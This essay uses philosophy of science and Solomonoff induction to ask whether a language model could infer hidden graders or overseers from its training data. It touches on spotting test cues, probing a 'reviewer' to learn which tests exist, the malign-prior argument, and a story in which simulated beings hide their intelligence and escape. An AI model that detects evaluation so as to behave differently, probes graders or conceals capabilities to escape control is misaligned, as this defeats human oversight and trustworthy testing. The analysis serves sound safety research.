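Gilbert Harman named inference to the best explanation in 1965. On his account, a reasoner may infer that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any alternative and the reasoner can reject those alternatives. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* notes that he gave only two sentences of guidance on comparing explanations. He expected the judgement to depend on which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and on which explains more. He didn't define these virtues or say how to weigh them, and they can conflict. In the coding task with hidden tests, a single grader would explain why a model habitually checks for empty lists, malformed dates and duplicate records. Three unrelated accidents of training would be a less unified explanation, but they would not require an unseen agent.

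Peter Lipton, who defended the inference in a book, divided it into two stages. According to Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the first stage uses background knowledge to discard all but the few explanations that are plausible from the start, and the second ranks those few by their explanatory merits. The top-ranked explanation must also be good enough to accept.

Cabrera adds that the facts must need explaining, and that low probability alone doesn't mean they do. Any particular person was unlikely to win the lottery, but somebody had to. Similarly, a language model assigns a tiny probability to almost every long passage, because it multiplies the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. A passage is evidence of an overseer only if an overseer would make it more probable than the alternatives would.

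### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to Harman's rule in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) because people can compare only the explanations they have thought of. If the true one is not among them, the best of them is still false. The rule therefore needs a further premise, that the candidates probably include the true explanation, and van Fraassen saw no reason to accept it.

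A small calculation shows how much damage a missing candidate can do. Suppose a prompt contains two clues that somebody will score the answer: a folder called "hidden_tests" and a request with none of the mess of real work. The reasoner starts with a probability of 0.01 for an overseer and 0.99 for no overseer. Each clue is 20 times likelier if there is an overseer, and given either hypothesis, the clues are independent of each other. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

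$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 20 \times 20 = \frac{400}{99} \approx 4.04$$

Odds of about four to one correspond to a probability of 0.80. This result depends on the clues being independent. If the same template always produced both, the second clue would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 0.17, its value after the first clue.

Now the reasoner considers a rival hypothesis, that the prompt is a textbook exercise and nobody will score the answer. Textbooks contain many tidy requests and toy folders, so this hypothesis predicts both clues as well as the overseer hypothesis does. Suppose we give it a prior probability of 0.09, taken entirely from "no overseer".

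| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative likelihood of both clues | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 0.01 | 400 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Textbook exercise | 0.09 | 400 | 36 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The probability of an overseer falls from 0.80 to 0.10, although the reasoner has received no new evidence. The first calculation was wrong because it treated "no overseer" as a single hypothesis that predicted the clues badly. Once "no overseer" includes the exercise, the two clues together are only about 11 times more likely with an overseer than without one, instead of 400 times.

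More clues of the same kind would not help, because each would be as likely under the exercise as under an overseer. The exercise would remain nine times as probable as the overseer, whose probability could never rise above 0.10. To return to 0.80, the reasoner would need evidence about 37 times as likely under an overseer as under either alternative. A later message pointing out a mistake in the reasoner's own answer might be enough, because a printed exercise doesn't change in response to what someone writes.

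The arithmetic also depends on which hypotheses are treated as competitors. Harman notes in *Competition for Evidential Support* that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and describes the principles for deciding when they compete as an unsolved problem. For example, developers could easily build a test from a textbook exercise, and then "exercise" and "overseer" would both be true. The table avoids this overlap only by stipulating that nobody will score the exercise.

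According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, always adding "none of the above" to the candidates seldom solves the problem of the bad lot, because that hypothesis makes no definite predictions. It would therefore rank low as an explanation even if one of the unconsidered theories it covers would have ranked first. Theo Kuipers instead weakened the rule's conclusion to say that the best available explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals, which could be so even in a bad lot.

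Stathis Psillos, a defender of scientific realism, replied that scientists don't choose their candidates blindly, since accepted theories already exclude most possibilities. Van Fraassen and his co-authors answer in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) that realists' best-known arguments for believing those theories also use inference to the best explanation. Cabrera grants that background beliefs can mislead, as when physicists rejected Einstein's light particles for years because they took light to be a wave. But if those beliefs were hopelessly unreliable, every method of going beyond the data would fail, so Cabrera sees no special problem for inference to the best explanation.

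This reply is persuasive for a reasoner with good background knowledge, but less so for one without it. Someone who has read about both software tests and textbooks is likely to think of both hypotheses in the example, while a system with no such knowledge might think of neither.

### Explanation and Bayes' rule

The worked example uses only prior probabilities and likelihoods, so a defender of Harman has to say what explanation contributes. Van Fraassen argued that there is no good answer. If explanatory merit never changes what Bayes' rule recommends, it is redundant, and if it does, anyone who follows it will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

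Suppose Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.80 that there is an overseer once both clues appear, but the reasoner plans to move to 0.90 because the explanation is satisfying. Beforehand, the reasoner considers 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is an overseer, with the sale cancelled unless both clues appear. A bookmaker buys this ticket from the reasoner and, if the clues appear, sells an identical one back for 90 cents. The two tickets cancel out, so the reasoner loses ten cents whether or not an overseer exists. With a small side bet on the clues, at odds the reasoner also considers fair, the bookmaker can ensure that the reasoner loses money whether or not the clues appear.

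Some philosophers accept the arithmetic but deny that it settles the matter, because a rule that loses money in such bets might have other advantages. Igor Douven and others have found that some rules with an explanatory bonus can, on average, assign a high probability to the true hypothesis faster.

Lipton instead proposed that explanatory considerations help to set the priors and likelihoods, which Bayes' rule then combines. This fits the example well, since the answer depended far more on the choice of hypotheses and priors than on the multiplication. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the proposal gives little guidance. Most Bayesians allow any coherent set of priors, so a reasoner with no interest in explanation might already favour the best explanation more strongly than someone who follows Lipton, and it's unclear what that reasoner should change.

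Van Fraassen also argued that a better explanation has to be more informative, and that a more informative claim can't be more probable. "A grader exists and wants working code" is no more probable than "a grader exists". But the point doesn't apply to hypotheses such as the overseer and the unscored exercise, since neither is an extension of the other. McCain and Poston, in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, compare the argument to a sceptical argument that we should never add a belief, because every addition increases information.

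### Using a hypothesis without believing it

Van Fraassen's own view of science, constructive empiricism, separates accepting a theory from believing it. A theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, accepting a theory involves believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist can use the theory of electrons to design experiments, and talk as though electrons exist, while remaining agnostic about whether they do.

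A predictor might similarly treat its inputs as if a grader had produced them. It would expect the same inputs whether or not it believed the grader existed, so that belief could affect its behaviour only if its goals concerned something beyond those inputs. The fourth level in the coding task, use, is therefore easier to reach than it may seem, because a working assumption about grading could shape a model's code even if the model had no settled view about who or what does the grading.

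Van Fraassen holds that what counts as observable depends on the observer's community. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a person close enough would see them. Human graders are observable to other humans in the same sense, but a system that receives only text could never see one. Paul Churchland imagined humanoids born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes and asked whether viruses would be observable for them. Van Fraassen replied that the answer depends on whether we count the humanoids as members of our epistemic community. By the same reasoning, whether graders count as observable for a language model would depend on whether the model belongs to the community whose writing it learned from.

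In another of van Fraassen's examples, a householder hears scratching in the wall, notices that cheese has disappeared, and infers that a mouse has moved in. Ladyman and colleagues argue that such everyday inferences are less ambitious than inferring that electrons exist, because the householder already believes that mice exist and is adding only one more. Inferring a grader would be a similarly modest step for a model that has learned from text that companies grade AI systems. It would be a much larger step for a system trained only on sensor readings, which would have to infer an entirely new kind of thing.

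Realists argue against stopping at empirical adequacy because, as Hilary Putnam held, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen replied with an analogy to evolution: scientists discard theories that predict badly, so it's no surprise that the survivors predict well. The analogy is even closer for a trained network, since training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. A network's success at predicting the effects of oversight is therefore weak evidence that it represents overseers. The network that predicted orbits, for example, did so without Newton's law of force.

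Van Fraassen thinks that rationality permits many beliefs it doesn't compel, including belief in unobservable things. He objects to a rule that would compel everyone to believe the best explanation. On this view, two reasoners with the same evidence could both be rational even if one believed in an overseer and the other remained agnostic. Assuming that a predictor is rational would therefore not be enough to show that it must infer an overseer.

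### Can a theory do without its hidden entities?

A more radical position would remove unseen entities from theories altogether. In the rater example, two rules for updating the next prediction replaced the rater without changing any forecast. The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that something similar is possible for any theory in formal logic whose axioms a computer could list. If we divide the theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, there is a second theory, with axioms a computer can recognise, that uses only the observational terms and has the same observational consequences.

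The proof is surprisingly simple. Let a program list all the observational theorems of the original theory as $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ For each one, form the new axiom

$$\underbrace{A_n \wedge A_n \wedge \cdots \wedge A_n}_{n \text{ copies}}$$

This axiom has the same content as $A_n$, and the repetition makes it recognisable. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, a computer counts the copies, runs the program until it has produced that many theorems, and compares the last one with the repeated sentence. The axioms no longer contain theoretical terms, but the program still needs the original theory to generate these axioms. They also usually form an endless list with no more structure than the observations themselves, although the rater's two rules are an exception because they are short.

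Carl Hempel turned the possibility of such replacements into a puzzle in "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958). Theoretical terms are meant to connect observations with other observations. If they do, laws that connect the observations directly could replace them, and if they don't, they are useless, so science could do without them either way.

Hempel answered that theories support probable inferences as well as deductions. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and burns the skin, but none of these properties proves that a substance is white phosphorus. A chemist who finds all of them can still conclude that it probably is, and hence that it will catch fire at about 30 °C. The theoretical term "white phosphorus" lets the chemist make a probable inference from some observations to another that can't be deduced from them. A critic could reply that a reasoner might learn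 the correlation between the smell and the fire without the theoretical term, but the reasoner would first have to see enough fires.

Theoretical terms are also useful when people apply a theory to a new domain. Craig's replacement preserves the consequences of the original theory taken alone, but when someone adds a new fact stated in theoretical terms, the original may yield predictions that the replacement does not. Suppose a model has a log of past scores. One theory is that the grader rewards whatever it can verify, and the replacement is that answers with sources have scored higher. Given the new fact that the grader can run code, the first theory predicts that working programs will start to score well. The replacement doesn't mention a grader, so it yields no such prediction. Similarly, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers used Newton's theory to infer an unseen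 planet, and observers later found Neptune.

### Manipulation instead of explanation

Ian Hacking, a philosopher who studied laboratory practice, thought that both sides gave explanation too much weight. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he argued that belief in electrons is justified because physicists use them to produce effects in something else. His example was an experiment in which physicists searching for quarks sprayed positrons and electrons onto a small metal ball to change its charge. Hacking held that one can believe in entities like these without believing any particular theory about them.

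Hacking made a related argument about microscopes. A machine makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see with the naked eye. Several kinds of microscope that work on unrelated physical principles all show the tiny grids with the intended shape. Hacking thought it absurd to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that saying we made the tiny grids already assumes that they exist, and that agreement between instruments need not have a true explanation. Critics of Hacking's criterion have also pointed out that astronomers believe in stars that nobody can manipulate.

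During ordinary pretraining, a model can't manipulate an overseer, because the next token in a document is the same whatever the model predicted. If manipulating unseen things were the only good reason to believe in them, a model couldn't get a good reason to believe in them from pretraining.

A model that runs programs or exchanges messages can get better evidence of an unseen agent. Suppose it finds that a comment addressed to "the reviewer" reliably gets an answer, and that it can use the answers to find out which tests exist. It would then have the kind of evidence that Hacking valued. But an automatic reply system might give the same answers, so successful manipulation would show that something outside the model responds to it, but not whether that thing is a person.

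### An agent or a mechanism

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) offers a test, based on prediction, for when an agent is a better hypothesis than a blind filter. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose good moves. The last approach, the intentional stance, ignores nearly all the physical detail. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if this approach predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

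In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained how such a pattern could be real and not just a convenient fiction. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every element. His main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. An observer who notices shapes called gliders can predict where they will go without calculating each cell, at the risk of an occasional error. Someone could build a chess computer out of such shapes, and an observer could predict its moves by treating it as a player.

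By this standard, the marks in the rater example give little reason to posit an agent, because the two rules that replace the rater are already short. The case for an agent would be stronger if the same source also chose essay topics, wrote comments and allowed extra time. The assumption that it wants students to argue carefully might then summarise decisions that would otherwise each need their own rule.

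But compression alone can give the wrong answer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideally placed to stop the water, so describing it as having that goal could fit everything it does, yet it would have done the same thing if the pipe had been wider. The paper therefore counts a system as an agent only if it would act differently if its actions had different effects.

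They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse chooses left or right and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore succeeds with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures change places. A mouse that has learned about the change will go left. Watching the mouse go right in the original set-up would not have revealed this. The test requires a change in the consequences of the action, and an opportunity for the mouse to learn of it.

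Online moderation provides a similar test. Suppose posts containing a certain insult keep disappearing from a forum, and users start to misspell the word. A fixed filter would miss the new spelling, but a moderator who wanted to stop insults would notice it and remove those posts too. If the misspelled posts also disappear, that favours the moderator explanation, whereas the earlier deletions fit either one. The text a predictor reads can contain this kind of evidence if it covers the period of change.

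The criterion applies to adaptive machinery as well as people. Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching on a heater that somebody had converted into a cooler. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. Likewise, a reinforcement learning process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally doesn't once its weights are frozen. So "an agent is training me" could be true of a model even if no human took part in that stage, because the training process itself would qualify. A program that scores code with a fixed set of tests would not qualify alone, but the program together with the developers who revise it would.

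*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a weakness in the formal version of this idea. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanism variables, such as the rule by which it decides. Their method doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The result therefore depends partly on how someone chose to describe the system. This matters less for the forum, where the question is whether the deletions would change when the old rule stopped working.

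### Rules for reasoners and facts about networks

Harman's rule, van Fraassen's objections and Hacking's criterion all concern what a reasoner ought to believe or may believe. So does the worked example, which gives the right probability for anyone who accepts its priors and likelihoods. None of them predicts what a trained network will compute. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* makes the same distinction for humans, between how they should reason and how they do. Someone who sees footprints on a beach may infer that a person walked there without considering radioactive decay as the cause, perhaps because they have never heard of it. A philosopher may require them to rule out the alternatives before the inference is justified, but that isn't evidence that they did so.

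Experiments show how far people can depart from the standard. Tania Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from two together. Most preferred the single disease until they learned that the pair was ten times as common. In other experiments, by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, people's estimates favored the better explanation more than Bayes' rule would, and those who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. A preference for good explanations can therefore help or mislead, depending on the problem.

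Some of the same ideas could describe a network, but they are hypotheses that experiments would need to test. Small transformers do represent something close to Bayesian beliefs about the hidden states of artificial processes. In a language model, the frequencies of different kinds of text in the training data could act as priors. If textbook exercises were nine times as common there as graded tests with the same features, a well-trained predictor should favour the exercise by about nine to one, even without a general preference for simple explanations. Dennett's idea of efficient description might also apply, since a network with limited capacity could benefit from using one representation for many effects of the same overseer. But training would favour that representation only where it improves prediction, and a collection of separate shortcuts might predict just as well.

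Craig's theorem is a fact about formal theories. It doesn't imply that a reasoner should stop positing hidden entities, or that a network will. The causal test for agency applies to whatever does the overseeing, so a moderator can meet it even if the predictor that reads the forum has no concept of a moderator.

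## What an ideal reasoner could infer from raw data alone

People sometimes miss the true explanation because they never think of it. A reasoner with enormous computing power would have this problem less, since it could consider a vast number of explanations, including some about its own makers, even if it had never read about them. Two thought experiments explore how much such a reasoner could infer: a short story about a civilisation that decodes an alien signal, and a mathematical ideal that weighs every computable explanation.

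### A civilisation that decodes its simulators

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, about one star every second. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, yet the light from these changes reaches Earth in a regular sequence. Reading "brighter" as 1 and "dimmer" as 0 gives a string of bits.

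Researchers study the string without knowing what it is about. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, so the signal isn't efficiently compressed. After 16,384 bits it starts to roughly repeat, which suggests a grid of 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. Neighbours within a row resemble each other more than neighbours within a column, which rules out a simple flat picture. The signal stops after 256 rows, or about four million bits, which take a month and a half to arrive.

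After years of work, two theories remain: the grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. To guard against theories tailored to the data, researchers show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224. Ten years later, a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of the automaton. The third grid gives information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look as expected.

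The civilisation has learned physics by this point, but it learns about the senders only millennia later, when the images show objects with tentacles that move other objects around and make signs, apparently to teach the word "rock". People infer from such slow lessons that the senders are not very bright, and work out how creatures like these could have evolved. They also become reasonably sure that their own universe is a simulation on a computer in the senders' world. They hide their intelligence, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and escape. This takes them half a billion years, which is three days in the senders' world.

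The inference to senders depends on two features of the story that a predictor's data may lack. First, the signal interrupts a sky that people already know well, so it is suspicious before anyone decodes it. A predictor that has only ever received the signal has nothing to compare it with. Second, the senders appear in their own images. If the images had shown only rocks, the same methods might have revealed the physics of the senders' world but almost nothing about the senders.

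### What the story assumes

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. In the essay's best-known passage, a superintelligent reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam is already considering general relativity by the third frame. This claim relies on assumptions about information, prior ideas and time.

On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Picking one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 bits, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40. A single grid in the story has four million bits, but such totals are upper limits on the information in the data. As the story acknowledges, repetition adds no information, and a reasoner can learn nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it.

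The civilisation can also try many ideas, including projections, calculus, cellular automata and evolution. Yudkowsky expects mathematicians to develop such tools in almost any universe, just as Riemann developed his geometries before Einstein had a use for them. The civilisation has half a billion years to think during three days of the senders' time, or about 1,900 years per second.

### The falling apple

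The computational physicist who blogs as titotal investigated the claim about the apple in 2023 and agreed that a reasoner could learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, and patterns disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple's speed is changing. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative, because it mostly repeats what the earlier ones have shown.

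Gravity is a much harder case. According to Newton, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them about ten billion times as hard. A video of both apples falling would show them moving in the same direction, not towards each other. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner would have to assume that something off screen is about $10^{25}$ times as massive as an apple. The frames would also fit a camera inside an accelerating spaceship or a floor that attracts every object, and neither explanation needs such a mass. Telling relativity apart from Newton's theory is harder still, and took precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun.

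titotal's own illustrations, a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, came from computer graphics projects whose code contained neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about their cause, which was people using graphics software.

One reply is that Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. A reasoner that worked through possible laws in order of mathematical simplicity might well reach relativity early. But titotal distinguishes inventing an equation from deducing it, and thinks what matters is whether the reasoner could achieve anything with what it learned from the frames. Another reply is that real apples depend on chemistry, and chemistry on deeper laws, so an apple is evidence for those laws. This works only if the reasoner has grounds to think the apple is real.

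What a reasoner can infer also depends on the form of the data. The signal in the story is repetitive enough for a reasoner to work out its layout. Efficient compression removes such regularities, and good encryption makes data look random to anyone without the key. Even obvious structure may be hard to interpret. Given a log from an unknown machine, a reasoner might learn to predict one column from another but have no way to tell whether the numbers are temperatures or distances.

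In 2022, readers of the story tried a small version of the task. They received an unexplained file and had to find the process that had generated it. Within two days, they had a short program that reproduced all 2,095 numbers exactly. The task was easier because the numbers were in a standard computer format, which some of them recognised, and because the file recorded the program's whole run rather than a few measurements of something larger. Their solution was complete, but it contained no information about the person who had set the puzzle.

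### A prior over every program

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, goes to the extreme that the story only gestures at. It considers every program that could have printed the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the prior weight of a string of bits $b$ as

$$\lambda_U(b) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum covers every program that makes $U$ print a string starting with $b$, leaving out those that merely add unnecessary bits to a shorter one. Roughly speaking, $\lambda_U(b)$ is the chance of getting $b$ by feeding coin flips to the machine as a program. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then $\lambda_U(b1)/\lambda_U(b)$.

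Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one of 500 bits and one of 510. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{2^{-500}}{2^{-510}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

If the 500-bit and 510-bit programs disagree about the next bit, the shorter program's answer gets a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. A ten-bit difference in length, little more than one typed character, therefore changes a program's weight by a factor of about 1,000. However, 1,024 different 510-bit programs would together have as much weight as the one 500-bit program.

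The problem of the bad lot doesn't arise for this ideal predictor as long as some program generates the data, because the sum includes that program from the start. If the program is 500 bits long, $\lambda_U(b)$ never falls below $2^{-500}$, so the predictor's total log loss never exceeds 500 bits, however long the data continue.

But the definition depends on the choice of $U$. Neth points out that on a strangely designed machine, the shortest program that starts by printing ten zeros might then print ones, whereas most people would expect another zero. Priors based on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. However, no computer can calculate any of them exactly, and computable approximations do not always converge. *Learning Universal Predictors*, a study of such approximations, calls the incomputability a significant barrier.

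### How simulators could enter the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this predictor might give heavy weight to the hypothesis that hidden agents are feeding it data. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument.

1. Somebody uses the universal prior to predict data on which an important decision depends, such as what a certain person will type next.
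2. One program that fits the data simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off the typing. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but the program also has to specify where and when to look.
3. Other short programs simulate other universes. Intelligent life may evolve in some of them, and the prior has no penalty for the immense running time this would take.
4. Inhabitants who discover that their physics is simple can infer that programs simulating them have weight in the prior. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to exploit this.
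5. They search for places where people rely on the prior for important decisions. They work out what data those people will see, and write the data at a spot in their own universe that a short program could read.
6. A program that simulates their universe and reads that spot now predicts the typing correctly. If it is shorter than the direct program, it gets more weight. At a decisive moment, the inhabitants can write something false.

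Xu uses an analogy to explain why describing our data by way of another universe might make the description shorter. Suppose a programming language required every letter of a command to appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs would be to spell out one command, "run the following as ordinary code", and put everything else in quotes.

Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate roughly how short a description of such a universe might be. In a suitable language, the game's rules fit into about six bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another eight, and a rule for reading the output two more. The figure for the starting pattern is the most doubtful, and Xu's final range for the total is 10 to 1,000 bytes. By a similarly rough estimate, the data available to the predictor before an important decision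 would contain at least a million bytes of information.

Only the comparison with the direct program matters, however. The lengths below are invented to show how it works.

| Part of the program | Direct program | Program with simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Where to read the output | 200 bits | 150 bits |
| Which of the simulators' target streams to read | none | 40 bits |
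| Total | 500 bits | 490 bits |

This example allows the simulators to imitate a trillion data streams, because 40 bits are enough to pick out one of that many. Their program is ten bits shorter than the direct one, so an ideal predictor would give it a probability of about 0.999. If they imitated a million times as many streams, picking one would take 60 bits. Their program would then be ten bits longer than the direct one, and its probability would be about 0.001. More data would not help decide between the two programs, because both print the same bits until the simulators deviate.

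The simulators have an advantage because they look only where influence is worth having, while the direct program has to single out one sensor from everything in the universe, including the insides of stars. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions would save the simulators 30 to 40 bits.

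### Can the simulators reach their target?

Much of the dispute concerns the second row of the table. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't observe which spot a program reads, or whether it prints a given mark as a 1 or a 0. Many of the simplest spots may also be out of their reach. For example, a short program might read one cell of the Game of Life from the first moment, long before any life has evolved to control it. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the direct program has a similar handicap, since "what this person types from this date on" is also complicated to read from a universe. Simulators can also write in many places at once. Both programs therefore need a pointer to what they read, but nobody has calculated which pointer is shorter for any real case.

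Perhaps an honest program could have the same advantage by searching for data that somebody is using for an important decision, without involving simulators. But it would have to define an important decision in code, whereas evolved beings could recognise one without such a definition. It is again unknown which of the two programs would take fewer bits.

Xu considers the objection that a program which predicts correctly and later deceives must be longer than one which only predicts correctly. This would be true if the deception were written into the program, but in Christiano's argument it follows from the simulators' plans, just as the tides follow from the law of gravity without a separate instruction. Rival groups of simulators would not necessarily cancel each other out either. A program ten bits shorter gets about 1,000 times the weight, so the group with the simplest universe might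 dominate. If a hundred groups were equally strong, each could act one percent of the time.

A deeper objection is that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so nobody in a computable universe can use it, and the simulators could find only people who use some approximation. A practical approximation would probably penalise slow programs, as the Speed Prior does, and simulating a whole universe is extremely slow. If the rule divided each program's weight by its running time, a 10-bit advantage would disappear once the simulators' program took 1,024 times as many steps as the direct one. The simulators might then have very little influence over the priors people use, even if they could influence the universal prior.

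The plan is also circular. A predictor's conclusions depend partly on programs that contain the simulators, and the output of those programs depends on what the simulators decide. An exact simulation of the predictor would have to include the simulators themselves and would run too slowly ever to catch up with them.

Defenders reply that good guesses would be enough, just as a student can often anticipate an examiner's marks without simulating the examiner's brain. This removes the contradiction. But a program that makes definite predictions drops out of the sum after a single wrong bit, so the simulators would have to guess correctly every bit the predictor had seen before the important decision.

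### A critic who changed his mind

Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the malign prior argument because he thought the universal prior simply reflected good reasoning. On that view, if the prior gives weight to simulators who might interfere, people should take them equally seriously, and there is no attack. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, writes that he changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so a program that reads them from a sensor attached to a thinking machine needs extra bits to specify that source. This penalty is unreasonable, since we already know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it. The penalty also gives simulators an advantage, because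 they would be interested only in decision-makers to begin with.

Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai between a real planet and a physical copy of it that simulators have built elsewhere. Suppose both universes have the same laws $P$ but different starting conditions, $I_1$ and $I_2$. If $K$ stands for the length of the shortest description, the two programs have the lengths

$$K(P) + K(I_1 \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

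$$K(P) + K(I_2 \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to one copy})$$

The second sum doesn't include the simulators' technology, because that technology develops by itself from the laws and starting conditions. If the corresponding terms are about equal, each copy has roughly the same weight as the original, so a trillion copies together outweigh it by about a trillion to one. People on the planet who trusted the prior would then expect constant departures from normal physics.

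According to Wyeth, ideal predictors would not expect simulators to intervene forever. The simulators' program must also specify when they interfere, and short descriptions are scarce. Only 1,024 moments, for instance, can have descriptions of exactly ten bits. Interventions would therefore have to become rare, and a predictor would gradually learn that it wasn't in that kind of simulation, though this might take many years.

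Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For the prior to be malign, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and contain enough computing power for enormous numbers of simulations. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about universes they can never visit, and perhaps coordinate with other simulators whose behaviour they can't compute. Wyeth compares the argument to a proof that God exists because one is a thinking being and not a rock.

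### Would it do any harm?

A 500-bit limit on total loss restricts how often the predictor can be badly wrong, but not when. If the predictor gives the simulators' program a probability of 0.999 and they deviate, it loses about ten bits and their program drops out. Fifty such errors would fit within the limit, and one might be enough to do harm if it came at the right moment. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes a similar point about a program that waits arbitrarily long before making a false prediction.

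Solomonoff induction also poses no direct danger, because nobody can run it, but other reasoners may still need to worry about simulators. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it. If so, the weight that simulators deserve depends mostly on how likely any reasoner should think it is that it lives in a simulation, and counting bits can't settle that. Wyeth's point about sensors still identifies one part of the weight that comes from a defect in the prior.

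### Simulators elsewhere and engineers here

Christiano's argument concerns agents in another universe who produce the data themselves and hope to mislead the predictor. They differ from a language model's engineers, who live in our universe, collect text that other people mostly wrote, and run the training. The argument would apply even to unedited footage from a security camera, provided that a decision depended on the footage, so it is not evidence that anyone curated the data or grades the predictions. A predictor that accepted the argument would believe in hidden agents but misidentify them.

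Suppose that an ideal predictor's data are the training texts of a language model, and that the best program simulates our universe and outputs those texts from the simulation. The simulated universe then contains the engineers, and the program has to get their choices right because those choices affect which text comes next. But it need not identify them as overseers. The simulation would also contain the machine that receives the texts, but even a perfect predictor of this kind would lack the self-locating knowledge that this machine is the one making the predictions, because a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is only a program that prints data.

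Little of this reasoning applies directly to a network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps. A standard transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token at a given context length, far too little to simulate a universe. Training also adjusts a single set of weights rather than keeping track of every possible program, so the network may never begin to learn a complicated hypothesis that improves predictions only when it is complete. The ideal predictor's guarantee therefore doesn't apply. For example, Vafa and colleagues' orbit-predicting transformer never recovered the law that Yudkowsky's reasoner would be considering after three frames.

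An ideal reasoner's limits on information also apply to a network, since no amount of computing can extract what the data don't contain. In the case of the curator who removed every insult, even an ideal reasoner would have to rely on its prior. But faint clues can add up. If each of 1,000 independent clues is one percent more likely if there is an overseer than if there isn't, together they multiply the odds of an overseer by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. An ideal reasoner would use all of them, while a network would first have to learn to detect each one. A network trained on text about AI companies can skip most of this work, because people have already described its likely overseers.

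## What pretraining on human text supplies and rewards

Pretraining text contains two kinds of evidence about overseers. Testimony is text that describes how people build, train and test language models. Traces are patterns that data selection leaves in the text, whether or not any document mentions them. For example, if a curator deletes every insult, the absence of insults is a trace, and a blog post explaining the policy is testimony.

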